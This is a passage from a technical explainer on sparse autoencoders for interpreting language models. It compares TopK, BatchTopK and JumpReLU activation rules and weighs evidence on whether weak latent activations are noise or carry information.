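where $L_0(\mathbf{x})$ is the number of latents that fire on the token. Here the cost of a marginal activation depends on how many other latents are active. With a target of 70, a 91st active latent raises the penalty by about $0.008\,\lambda$, but a 51st lowers it by the same amount. On a token with few active latents, this loss can therefore favour a weak activation even if it slightly worsens the reconstruction.

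## How TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders keep only the strongest activations

Anyone training a JumpReLU autoencoder has to adjust the penalty until L0 is close to their target. A TopK autoencoder takes that target, $k$, as a setting and lets $k$ latents fire on every token. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed the method in 2013 as the k-sparse autoencoder. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to large language models at OpenAI. The largest autoencoder in the paper had 16 million latents and was trained on activations from GPT-4.

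### Ranking the pre-activations

The encoder and decoder work as before, and only the activation function changes. It ranks all the pre-activations on a token, passes the $k$ largest at their full value and sets the rest to zero:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest pre-activations on the token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Since the ranking already guarantees sparsity, the loss needs no sparsity penalty. The main loss is the reconstruction error, $\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$, which does not shrink the activations. To check this, Gao and colleagues took trained autoencoders, kept the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed, and searched for the activation sizes that best reconstructed the input. These were larger on average than the encoder's own activations for ReLU autoencoders, as expected from shrinkage, but not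 for TopK autoencoders.

The OpenAI code also applies a ReLU, in case one of the $k$ largest pre-activations is negative. The team found this almost never happened for reasonable values of $k$. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, report that the $k$th largest pre-activation is often negative when $k$ is larger, so fewer than $k$ latents fire. In that case, any latent with a positive pre-activation fires.

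Ranking makes dead latents more of a problem. The reconstruction error sends gradients only to the latents that fired, so a latent that never makes the top $k$ gets no training signal and may stay silent for good. In OpenAI's tests without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died. Starting each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction helped, and so did an auxiliary loss called AuxK. It takes what the active latents failed to reconstruct, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and has the dead latents reconstruct that instead. From the latents that haven't fired for 10 million tokens, it selects the 512 or so with the largest pre-activations and decodes them into an estimate $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$. The full loss is

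$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\, \|\mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}}\|_2^2, \qquad \alpha = 1/32$$

*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which uses a version of this loss, holds $\mathbf{e}$ fixed when computing gradients, so the extra term trains only the dead latents. A dead latent gradually learns to represent something the other latents don't capture, until its activation ranks high enough for it to fire by itself. AuxK adds about 10% to training compute, and only 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead.

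### A rank is not a minimum strength

Suppose $k = 3$, and consider two tokens on which every latent not listed has a negative pre-activation:

- Token A: 5, 4, 0.2, 0.1
- Token B: 5, 4, 3, 2.5, 2

On token A, the 0.2 activation ranks third, so TopK keeps it. The 2.5 activation on token B is more than twelve times as strong, but TopK sets it to zero because it ranks fourth. If the 0.2 is leakage from another feature and the 2.5 is a real instance, TopK has produced a false positive on token A and a false negative on token B.

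Gao and colleagues point out that a TopK autoencoder without an encoder bias is equivalent to a JumpReLU autoencoder whose threshold changes with each input so that exactly $k$ latents fire. On token A that threshold lies between 0.1 and 0.2, and on token B between 2.5 and 3. An additional latent with a pre-activation of 1 on both tokens would therefore fire on A but not on B. In the gated and JumpReLU designs, where each latent has its own fixed threshold, it would fire on both tokens or on neither.

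With an orthonormal dictionary, the L0 penalty keeps an activation if $z^2 > \lambda$. For this rule to make the same choices as TopK, $\lambda$ would have to be between 0.01 and 0.04 on token A and between 6.25 and 9 on token B. *Priors in Time* (2025) formally describes TopK as having a separate multiplier for each input, which plays the role of $\lambda$. TopK therefore keeps an activation that lowers the squared error by 0.04 on token A but drops one that would lower it by 6.25 on token B.

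Gao and colleagues list as a limitation that their method forces every token to use exactly $k$ latents, which they call "likely suboptimal". They would have preferred to constrain the average number of latents per token. They also credit TopK with making latents cleaner by setting small activations to zero. TopK does remove the weakest activations on tokens where far more than $k$ latents have positive pre-activations, but on tokens with few strong latents, it keeps weak ones to fill the remaining places.

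In a real autoencoder, the activations around the cutoff are much closer together than in this example. Huang and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and measured the gap between the weakest activation kept and the strongest one dropped. With $k = 128$, the gap was below 0.01 on 54% of their test examples. They then compared passages with paraphrases to see which latents stayed active when only the wording changed. Of the activations nearest the cutoff, 94.1% disappeared in the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it. One latent that ranked 128th in the original passage, 0.022 above the cutoff, fell to 155th in the paraphrase.

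Some of this would happen with any threshold, since the activations nearest to it are always the easiest to lose. The study did not test a fixed threshold, but its results for different values of $k$ are more informative. For latents that fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, the chance of surviving a paraphrase fell from 0.645 at $k = 32$ to 0.497 at $k = 128$, while dictionary size made almost no difference. A larger $k$ admits lower-ranked activations, which seem to depend more on the exact wording. One reservation is that the researchers averaged the activation vectors over each passage before running the test, although the autoencoders had learned to reconstruct single tokens.

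They also tried to fix this by adding a loss term that trained the latents active on a passage to outrank their closest competitors on the paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the survival rate of the rarer latents from 0.467 to 0.555 with almost no change in reconstruction error, so at least some of the lost latents must have been responding to something still present in the paraphrase. However, the added term did not help on the larger Gemma 2 9B.

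### What happens to the signals that TopK cuts

When TopK removes the 2.5 from token B, it also affects what the other latents learn. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that if a latent ever fires on a token where another feature is present but that feature's latent is cut, the correct set of latents is not even a local minimum of the average reconstruction error. Their proof assumes that the features are at right angles to each other and that each latent's encoder and decoder share one direction.

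On token B, the first latent fires at 5, and the fourth, at 2.5, misses the cut. Tilt the first latent's direction slightly toward the fourth feature, by an amount $\varepsilon$. The squared error along these two directions becomes

$$\frac{(5\varepsilon - 2.5)^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2}$$

which is 6.25 without a tilt and 3.96 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. On a token where the first feature is present at 5 and the fourth is absent, the same tilt adds an error of only $25\varepsilon^2/(1+\varepsilon^2)$, or 0.25. For small tilts the gain is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and the cost to $\varepsilon^2$, so if tokens like B occur at all, some amount of tilt lowers the average error.

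The tilted first latent now also responds to the fourth feature. When that feature appears at 2.5 without the first feature, the latent has a pre-activation of about 0.25. If fewer than k features are active on the token, as on token A, TopK keeps this weak activation. Dropping real signals on tokens with many active features can therefore create weak false positives on tokens with few.

One remedy is to let $k$ vary between inputs. *AdaptiveK* (2025) estimates how complex each input is and converts the estimate into a value of $k$. *SoftSAE* (2026) learns during training how many latents to use for each input, but requires more computation. Setting $k = 2$ on token A and $k = 5$ on token B would keep every strong activation and remove both weak ones. But AdaptiveK always keeps $k$ activations, so to remove only the weak ones, its estimate of complexity must give a $k$ equal to the number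 of strong latents.

### BatchTopK: one budget for many tokens

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, took up the suggestion of constraining the average number of activations per token. During training, an autoencoder processes tokens in batches. BatchTopK ranks the pre-activations of all $n$ tokens in a batch together and keeps the $n \times k$ largest. The average is still $k$ per token, but a token can have more or fewer. The loss is the same as for TopK, including the auxiliary term.

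With tokens A and B as the batch and $k = 3$, BatchTopK keeps six activations in total. The six largest pre-activations are 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, so it keeps two for token A and four for token B. The errors below assume an orthonormal dictionary, where each omitted activation adds its square to the error.

| | Pre-activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps | Squared error, TopK | Squared error, BatchTopK |
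|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 5, 4, 0.2, 0.1 | 5, 4, 0.2 | 5, 4 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Token B | 5, 4, 3, 2.5, 2 | 5, 4, 3 | 5, 4, 3, 2.5 | 10.25 | 4 |

BatchTopK drops the 0.2, which adds almost no reconstruction error, and keeps the 2.5 instead. Both tokens now have the same cutoff, between 2 and 2.5, and the same $\lambda$, between 4 and 6.25.

In a BatchTopK autoencoder that Bussmann and colleagues examined, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. The marker that opens a text accounted for many of the lowest counts, and its activation vector carries little information. TopK would have used as many latents for it as for any other token.

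The cutoff still depends on which other tokens are in the batch. In a batch of two copies of token A, the 0.2 fires on both because the batch has to keep six activations. In a batch of two copies of token B, the 2.5 misses the cutoff again. Bussmann and colleagues trained with 4,096 tokens per batch, which should make the cutoff much steadier. But someone who wants to know which latents fire on one sentence may not have 4,096 tokens to rank it against, and the answer shouldn't depend on which tokens they pick.

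After training, BatchTopK therefore replaces the ranking with a fixed threshold. The researchers ran a number of batches through the autoencoder, noted the smallest activation that survived in each, and took the average:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{X}}\big[\min\{f_{i}(\mathbf{x}) : \mathbf{x} \in \mathbf{X},\; f_{i}(\mathbf{x}) > 0\}\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{X}$ is a batch, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of latent $i$ on token $\mathbf{x}$ after the ranking. In the batch of tokens A and B, the smallest activation kept is 2.5. If the smallest one kept in a second batch were 2.1, the average would be 2.3, and after training any latent would fire if its pre-activation exceeded 2.3. The 0.2 on token A would then always be set to zero, regardless of which other latents are active. This threshold doesn't exactly reproduce the ranking, since the 2.1 was kept in training but would now be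 set to zero, and L0 on new text may differ somewhat from $k$.

People still use the method this way. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains all its autoencoders with BatchTopK and then switches to a single threshold, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the same procedure. So a BatchTopK autoencoder used after training has a minimum activation strength, unlike a TopK one. But training doesn't optimize that minimum. It depends on the choice of $k$, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it falls as $k$ rises, since a lower cutoff lets more latents fire. A large $k$ therefore allows weak activations again.

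### One threshold for latents of different scale

A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each latent, while BatchTopK ends up with one threshold for all of them. Suppose one latent reaches about 20 when its feature is present and up to 4 through leakage, while another reaches about 2 and up to 0.3. Thresholds of 5 and 1 would separate signal from leakage, but a single threshold can't, because it would have to be at least 4 for the first latent and below 2 for the second. With a threshold of 3, the second latent never fires and the first still responds to some leakage. Lowering the threshold to 1 lets the second latent fire but also lets in more leakage on the first.

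Part of the difference in scale between latents comes from the length of their decoder directions, since an activation of 1 adds more to the reconstruction if the direction is longer. Gao and colleagues rescale every decoder direction to length one after each training step. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which ranks latents from all the layers of a model together, multiplies each pre-activation by the length of the latent's decoder weights before ranking, and calls this common practice. Both methods rank latents by how much each would add to the output. That doesn't help with the two latents above if both decoder directions already have length one, because the leakage of 4 still adds more to the output than the true activation of 2 and so ranks higher.

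The encoder bias can partly solve this problem because it shifts each latent's cutoff separately. With $\theta = 3$, a bias of 2 would raise the second latent's true activations to 4 and its leakage to 2.3, so the latent would fire in the right places. But it would output 4 where the correct value is 2. This is the opposite of the error in a ReLU autoencoder, where lowering the bias makes activations too small.

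Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and found signs of such a workaround. Encoder biases varied much more widely in the BatchTopK autoencoders, which the researchers attribute to the threshold receiving no gradient, so that training cannot adjust it together with the encoder. They also suspect that one L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. A histogram showed how strongly the training activations project onto the decoder directions. At an L0 of 750, its central peak was narrower than at 200, which would mean less mixing of features, but it also had a large hump at high values, which suggested more. At high L0, JumpReLU autoencoders did considerably better on sparse probing, a test of how well a handful of latents can classify texts, and their thresholds were also more spread out. These results fit the idea that latents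 need different thresholds, but they don't isolate the cause, because the two kinds of autoencoder also had different training losses.

A BatchTopK autoencoder can be given a separate threshold for each latent after training. *MetaSAEs* (2026) did this because it counted which latents fire together, and under the batch ranking those counts would have changed with the batch. It ran 5 million tokens through the autoencoder and chose each latent's threshold so that the latent fired as often as it had under the ranking. This makes the firings reproducible but not more accurate, because a latent that fired mostly on leakage under the ranking gets a threshold low enough to keep doing so.

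The table compares the five designs, with separate entries for BatchTopK during training and after it. The JumpReLU entry describes the version with the original L0 penalty. Anthropic's tanh version also penalises the size of activations, though mainly weak ones.

| Design | What decides whether a latent fires | Minimum strength above zero? | Set per latent? | Activation size penalised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
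| ReLU | Its pre-activation is positive | No | No | Yes, by the L1 penalty |
| Gated | Its gate is open, which amounts to exceeding $\theta_i$ | Yes | Yes | Only the gate values, not the activations |
| JumpReLU | Its pre-activation exceeds $\theta_i$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| TopK | It ranks among the $k$ largest on the token | No | No | No |
| BatchTopK, in training | It ranks among the $n \times k$ largest in the batch | No, the cutoff varies with the batch | No | No |
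| BatchTopK, in use | Its pre-activation exceeds $\theta$ | Yes | No, one for all latents | No |

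## The case that weak activations are noise to be removed

The designers of these autoencoders wanted better reconstructions from fewer active latents, but several also believed that the weak activations they were deleting were mostly mistakes. If they are right, a description based on a latent's strong activations is correct and doesn't need to be broadened to cover the weak ones, because those are mostly cases where the latent fires when it shouldn't.

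### Why a latent fires when its feature is absent

Rajamanoharan and colleagues open their JumpReLU paper with the same argument as the earlier toy example for gated autoencoders. When a feature is absent, its pre-activation is low but not always negative, so a ReLU lets through false positives that a threshold would remove.

Gao and colleagues say that TopK makes latents more monosemantic, or more consistent with a single meaning, across random activating examples. A latent's strongest examples tend to look consistent in any autoencoder design.

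One latent that the team found repeatedly in GPT-2 small fits the argument well. It tracks the first token of a passage, where its activation is nearly always between 14.6 and 14.8. But it fires on about 30% of all tokens, mostly later ones and at much lower strengths, and the team could find no meaning in those weaker activations. They suspect interference from the first-token direction. Because the passages were 64 tokens long, first tokens make up only 1.6% of the text and can account for only about one in twenty of the latent's firings.

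The first-token latent always seemed to have a partner whose decoder direction was almost exactly opposite and whose activations looked meaningless. The researchers guess that the partner cancels the first-token latent's spurious activations. If so, the noise takes up two of the $k$ active latents and contributes nothing. TopK did not remove this noise, but a fixed threshold of 10 on the first-token latent probably would, with almost no downside.

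Two other latents in the same autoencoders suggest that some weak activations are meaningful. One fires more strongly towards the end of a passage and the other towards the beginning. In both cases, it looked to the team as though TopK was cutting off lower values that belonged to the pattern.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. They describe one latent over a million tokens, with normally distributed pre-activations that have a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group:

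- The feature is absent on 990,000 tokens, and the mean pre-activation is 0.
- It is strongly present on 8,000 tokens, with a mean of 2.
- It is faintly present on 2,000 tokens, with a mean of 0.8.

Two measures describe how well the latent detects its feature. Precision is the share of its firings where the feature is present, and recall is the share of tokens with the feature on which the latent fires:

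$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true firings}}{\text{true firings} + \text{false positives}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{true firings}}{\text{true firings} + \text{missed instances}}$$

The last column of the table covers only the weakest firings, those less than 0.1 above the threshold.

| Threshold | False positives | True firings | Precision | Recall | True share of the weakest firings |
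|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 495,000 | 9,992 | 2% | 99.9% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 47,300 | 9,683 | 17% | 97% | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 1,336 | 8,738 | 87% | 87% | 21% |
| 1.2 | 31 | 8,151 | 99.6% | 82% | 85% |

With a threshold of 0, the latent fires on half of the tokens where the feature is absent, and these false positives far outnumber the true firings. Raising the threshold to 0.9, three standard deviations above the mean activation on those tokens, removes 99.7% of the false positives. It also removes about 1,250 of the faint instances but only one of the strong ones, so it works very well for someone who cares mainly about strong instances.

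The weakest surviving activations are still unreliable. Between 0.9 and 1.0 there are 912 false positives and 236 true firings, so only 21% are correct. A token from the faint group is far more likely to land in this band than a token without the feature, but there are 495 times as many tokens without it. About one in nine of the remaining firings are in this band, so random samples of the latent's activations will often include them.

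A threshold of 1.2 fixes most of this, but it also removes 91% of the faint instances. Without any faint instances, precision and recall at the same threshold would both be 99.6%. The noise view is therefore most convincing for features that are either clearly present or clearly absent.

### Simpler explanations for TopK latents

Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU using an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), a program that explains a latent with short patterns of tokens. They wanted to detect overly broad explanations without using much compute. For example, if a latent fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", the explanation "stop" scores well in the older simulation test, even though the latent doesn't fire on most uses of the word.

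N2G builds its explanation by editing the text and running the model again:

1. It takes up to 16 random passages on which the latent fires.
2. It removes tokens from the beginning of each passage until it finds the shortest ending that still activates the latent at half its original strength or more.
3. It replaces the remaining tokens with a padding token to see which ones matter. Any position that can change without silencing the latent becomes a wildcard.
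4. It inserts a padding token at the beginning to check whether the pattern depends on its position in the text.

For the "don't stop" unit, the pattern should keep both words, because replacing "don't" would stop the unit from firing. The explanation is a collection of such patterns. The researchers then measured how many of another 16 random firings the patterns matched.

Precision and recall here describe the explanation of the latent. Recall is the share of the latent's firings that match a pattern in the explanation. A spurious firing usually matches none, so it lowers recall. Precision is the share of matches on which the latent fires, so it falls when the latent stays silent on a genuine instance.

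On GPT-2 small, explanations of TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of explanations of ReLU latents and just over 0.9 times the precision. Both autoencoders had the same number of latents and a similar L0. This is the expected result if TopK removes many spurious firings but also misses a few real instances.

The recall ratio also gives a rough estimate of the noise. If N2G's patterns match the same share of genuine firings in both designs, and no spurious ones, then the share of firings that are genuine must be more than 1.5 times as high for TopK as for ReLU. TopK's share can't exceed 100%, so ReLU's must be less than two thirds, and more than a third of ReLU firings must be spurious.

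That estimate is reliable only if N2G measures both designs equally well, and it may not. The OpenAI team acknowledges that N2G captures only very simple patterns. A latent that tracks sarcasm would therefore have low recall even if every firing were correct. If TopK learns more latents for particular phrases, its recall would be higher even if its activations were no less noisy. The comparison also counts only whether a latent fires, and latents that fire almost everywhere are trivial to explain on that measure. Most importantly, the two autoencoders were trained differently and learned different directions. Applying several thresholds to one trained ReLU autoencoder and running N2G each time would have isolated the effect of removing weak activations.

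The team found that most latents in their GPT-2 autoencoders seemed interpretable even on random activations, but they listed as a limitation that many random activations, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic". They hoped that better techniques, more latents and longer training would help.

Human ratings of thresholded latents don't settle the question either. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed five raters examples from the whole activation range of 405 latents and asked whether each latent was mostly monosemantic. Gated, TopK and JumpReLU latents received similar ratings, but the study had no ReLU autoencoder to compare them with.

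### Precision and recall against known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so counting a latent's false positives directly requires artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* builds each activation vector from 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 features present at a time. Most features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can appear only with its more general parent. The researchers trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents, matched each latent to the feature closest to its decoder direction, and compared when the two were active.

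The vectors have an average length of 28. A vector of that length typically has a component of about 1 along a random direction in 768 dimensions, while a feature that is present has an average strength of 4 to 5. This interference is clearly weaker than the signal, but with thousands of rare features it can still cause many false positives.

The researchers combined precision and recall into one score, F1:

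$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

As L0 increased from 15 to 45, recall rose and precision fell, as they do in the invented example when the threshold is lowered. *SynthSAEBench* notes that earlier studies on language models found the same tradeoff. A Matryoshka autoencoder had the highest F1, about 0.88. This is a BatchTopK variant whose latents form nested groups that must each reconstruct the input on their own. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed almost identically at an L0 of 20 or 25.

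In a version of the data with deeper hierarchies, all the autoencoders had an L0 of 25. The ReLU autoencoder did poorly on every measure, while JumpReLU and BatchTopK ranked in the middle. This supports thresholds more directly than the N2G result does, because the features are known. But the autoencoders were trained separately, so the difference in performance may come from their directions as well as their cutoffs.

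With supervised training, a single direction and a well-chosen cutoff can detect features accurately. The researchers trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, using labels for whether the feature was present. They then tried 499 cutoffs per feature and kept the one with the best F1. The probes averaged 0.98 precision, 0.97 recall and 0.974 F1.

Like a probe, a JumpReLU latent fires when the projection onto one direction exceeds a threshold, so in principle it could do as well as one. In this data, a threshold on the right direction can therefore remove nearly all the noise and keep nearly all the true instances. The autoencoders do worse because training without labels doesn't find the best combination of direction and threshold.

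Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 autoencoders on the same artificial data, using five designs at seven levels of L0. F1 fell steadily as L0 rose from 15 to 45 for ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK alike. Chanin attributes this to false positives. Every firing without the matching feature lowers precision, so F1 falls when more latents fire than there are features present. An L0 of 34 is already too high by this standard, because some of the 34 features present at a time are among the 12,288 rarer ones that the autoencoder has no room to track. A JumpReLU autoencoder can still produce many false positives if its penalty is weak and its thresholds are low.

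Chanin also measured how well the latents' decoder directions match the true feature directions. The matches stayed about as good or improved slightly as L0 increased. In this data, detecting when a feature is present therefore calls for a lower L0 than finding its direction, for example to add it to a model's activations.

The usual tests on language models may not reveal these false positives. In sparse probing, a classifier learns to recognise a property from a few latents and can set its own threshold for each one, so excess weak firing barely lowers an autoencoder's score. In Chanin's artificial version of the test, classifiers that used 16 latents were over 99% accurate on single features for almost every autoencoder. However, half of the examples contained the feature, which makes a noisy detector of a rare feature look better than it is.

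These benchmarks show that thresholds work when weak activations are noise, but weak activations in the artificial data are largely noise by design. A typical feature's strength has a mean of 4 to 5 and a standard deviation of only about 0.6, so the data contains almost no faint instances like those that caused most of the losses in the invented example.

*SynthSAEBench* also tested dropping this assumption, by raising the standard deviation in steps from 0.5 to 10. F1 fell for every design when strengths varied widely, which the researchers attribute to weak instances being hard to tell from interference. Part of the fall may be an artefact, because at a standard deviation of 10 the benchmark's formula gives about a third of all instances a strength of exactly zero. If the scoring still counts those as present, no detector could find them. A fall still makes sense, because an activation's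 size can't separate real instances from interference once they are equally weak.

The researchers acknowledge that real models may also contain features that are not single directions, or other structure that nobody has thought to simulate.

### Why removing too much creates noise

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too low an L0 makes latents mix correlated features. Setting the cutoff high therefore risks more than the loss of a few faint instances, which would be acceptable if weak activations were only noise. In their simplest experiment, five orthogonal features were each present 40% of the time, so an average of two were active. One of them tended to appear with the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly.

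The researchers then lowered L0 to 1.8 and started the autoencoder from the correct solution. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features all acquired a component of the shared feature. When the researchers made the correlation negative instead, the four latents acquired a negative component of the shared feature.

Negative correlations are common in text, since most topics exclude most others. The researchers imagine, for example, a latent for French poetry with a negative component of Harry Potter. Such mixtures bring back the kind of noise the cutoff was supposed to remove. The researchers also believe that most commonly used sparse autoencoders have an L0 that is too low, although they can only estimate the right value for a language model.

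The damage depends on when the autoencoder becomes sparse. In the larger artificial model, where 11 features are present on average, an autoencoder whose L0 started at 20 and gradually fell to 11 learned the correct features. Another started at 2 and rose to 11, and many of its latents were still wrong at the end. Starting with too many active latents and cutting the weak ones later therefore seems much safer than starting too sparse. Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe also starts with more active latents and becomes sparser during training.

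## The case that weak activations carry information

One view is that many weak activations are faint, partial or uncertain instances of the feature, and that later layers of the language model use them. For example, a mention of Alcatraz might weakly activate the Golden Gate Bridge latent. If weak activations are noise instead, deleting them should not hurt the model's performance.

One way to test whether weak activations carry information is to keep a trained autoencoder fixed and remove only its weakest activations. Any change in the reconstruction error or the model's loss must then come from the removal. Comparing a ReLU autoencoder with a thresholded one can't isolate this effect, because the two also learn different directions.

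### Ways to cut a trained autoencoder

A global threshold sets every activation below a single value to zero, in any latent. A per-latent threshold uses a different value for each latent, such as a tenth of that latent's maximum. A per-token limit keeps the $k'$ largest activations on each token, as TopK does, but $k'$ need not match any value used in training. The table applies all three to one invented token with four active latents.

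| Latent's maximum | Activation on this token | Global threshold of 0.5 | Threshold at 10% of the maximum | Limit of 3 per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The 0.4 activation is weak, at 5% of its latent's maximum. The 0.3 activation is smaller, but it is 60% of its latent's maximum, so it is probably a clear instance of whatever that latent tracks. Only the per-latent threshold keeps the 0.3 activation, because a global threshold removes activations that are small in absolute terms, even if they are strong for their latent.

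Even so, a global threshold should give the best reconstruction for any given number of activations removed. In an orthonormal dictionary, removing an accurate activation $f$ adds $f^2$ to the squared error, so removing the smallest activations adds the least error. The same is true with L1 shrinkage, where the added error is $f^2 + \lambda f$, which also increases with $f$.

Lowering the encoder bias also shrinks the activations that survive, so it isn't equivalent to applying a global threshold, although people sometimes treat it that way. In a test of weak activations, this shrinkage could outweigh the effect being measured. Suppose that 50 latents fire weakly on a token, at strengths spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and 50 more fire strongly. Under the same assumptions as before, cutting the weak ones adds about 0.17 to the squared error. Lowering every bias by 0.1 also removes them,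 but it adds another 0.5 by shrinking the strong ones, so three quarters of the added error would come from the strong activations.

### Halving the active latents of a small model

In an informal 2024 experiment, a group of interpretability researchers made such cuts to autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M-deduped, a language model with 70 million parameters. The autoencoders reconstructed the layer 3 residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. As is usual, when 20 latents fired on a token, the strongest five or so made a decent amount of sense, and the other 15 made less and less.

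The researchers wanted to know whether those lower activations helped the model or recorded noise in its internal vectors. They reasoned that an autoencoder trained to copy a vector will also copy any noise in it. Removing activations that only copy noise should therefore increase the reconstruction error without changing the model's prediction loss.

Reconstruction error and cross-entropy, the model's prediction loss, both rose when the researchers cut weak activations. Of the four cutting methods they tried, the global threshold did best, halving L0 while raising cross-entropy by about 0.08. The two measures worsened in much the same way, which the researchers took as evidence against the noise explanation. They found the same pattern in autoencoders trained to other levels of sparsity.

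One reader noticed that the loss was above 5.0 everywhere, although a much simpler one-layer model reaches about 4.3 on short passages. The loss was high partly because this version of Pythia predicts poorly on text that doesn't begin at the start of a document. The researchers had also tested the autoencoders on a different dataset from the one they trained them on. When they repeated the test on the original dataset, the loss came down and the results were similar, except at low L0. They did not redo the comparison of the four methods, which also came from a different autoencoder. The 0.08 is therefore rough, but it seems safe to conclude that the cuts hurt the model.

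A rise in a language model's loss after deleting weak activations does not clearly show that they carry information, because adding a random vector to the model's activations also tends to raise its loss. The natural control is a random error of the same length as the one the deletion produces. If the deletion raises the loss more than the random error does, the deleted activations must have carried something the model uses.

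Weak activations can also be useful when the latent's feature is absent. As the JumpReLU calculation showed, an activation can reduce the error just as much when it fills in for a feature that has no latent of its own. It can also correct another latent's mistake, as in the opposed pair of latents that OpenAI's researchers found in GPT-2. Removing such activations would increase the error, even though the latent's description is false at low strengths.

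The same researchers also tried to discourage weak activations during training by replacing the L1 penalty with a penalty on the square root of each activation. The new penalty is ten times as large as L1 for an activation of 0.01 and half as large for an activation of 4. The median activation rose from 0.28 to 0.43, and the autoencoders achieved a lower loss for the same L0, except at an L0 of around 15, where they did worse. Fewer, stronger activations can apparently carry some of the information that the weak ones carried, so removing weak activations after training may overstate how much an autoencoder trained to avoid them would lose.

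### Progressive codes

In a progressive code, part of the message already gives a fair approximation of the whole, and each further part improves it. Some image formats, for example, show a blurred picture that sharpens as the file loads. Gao and colleagues tested whether autoencoders have this property when latents are added from strongest to weakest. After training, they replaced the activation function with a TopK that kept $k'$ latents and measured the reconstruction error at different values of $k'$. They also tried a fixed threshold, which, unlike TopK, lets the number of active latents vary between tokens.

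| Trained with | As $k'$ rises | Fixed threshold compared with a limit per token |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | Error falls until slightly above the training $k$, then rises substantially | Same below the training L0, worse above it |
| Multi-TopK | Error keeps falling | Nearly the same throughout |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | Error falls until every positive pre-activation is in use | Same |

Up to the training $k$, even the lowest-ranked activations improve the reconstruction on average, as the information view predicts. Far beyond $k$, extra activations make it worse, though the effect on the language model's loss was milder. The researchers describe this as a kind of overfitting to $k$.

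Leakage is a likely reason. During training, the top $k$ latents learn to reconstruct the vector without the others. A latent that ranks far below them can still have a positive pre-activation, say 0.5, because its direction overlaps with theirs. If they already reconstruct the vector's component along that direction, letting the latent fire raises the squared error by 0.25. Training never corrects this because the latent never fires on such tokens.

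Multi-TopK corrects it by training with two limits at once. For example, the loss can be

$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k)$$

where $\mathcal{L}(k)$ is the reconstruction error with $k$ active latents. The second term makes the activations ranked between $k$ and $4k$ useful as well. That was enough to give a progressive code over every $k'$ in the test, at the price of slightly worse reconstruction at $k$ itself. So the same rank can hold noise in one autoencoder and useful signal in another, depending on whether training ever used it.

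The fixed threshold probably does worse above the training L0 because it spreads the extra activations unevenly. If a threshold doubles the average number of active latents, some tokens will have three or four times as many as in training, and the harm is greatest for those tokens. With Multi-TopK the extra activations no longer do harm, so their distribution hardly matters.

The two methods coincide below the training L0, which is perhaps more surprising. A fixed threshold can drop an activation of 0.2 on one token and keep one of 2.5 on another, which should give a better reconstruction for the same L0. In these autoencoders, this flexibility barely improved reconstruction, possibly because they had learned to spread each vector over exactly $k$ latents.

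### Training with weak activations and removing them later

Gao and colleagues also observed that, to get a low L0 from a ReLU autoencoder, it is sometimes better to train with a light L1 penalty and cut the weak activations afterwards than to train with a heavy penalty. This may be partly because a light penalty shrinks the surviving activations less.

The directions may be better too. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) describes an experiment that separates the quality of the decoder directions from the quality of the encoder. The researchers threw away the encoders of several trained autoencoders and chose the active latents with a search algorithm called gradient pursuit. It begins with no active latents and repeats three steps:

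1. Find the latent whose decoder direction best matches what the reconstruction still lacks.
2. Add it to the active set.
3. Adjust the strengths of all the latents in the set to reduce the error.

The search stops after a set number of rounds, so the researchers could compare every dictionary at the same L0. The dictionary from an autoencoder trained with an L0 of 99 was best, even when the search could use far fewer latents. At 20 active latents, it performed better than the dictionary from an autoencoder trained for that level. Keeping only the top activations of the original encoder led to a similar conclusion. The main results are from a one-layer model, but the researchers saw similar results in larger ones.

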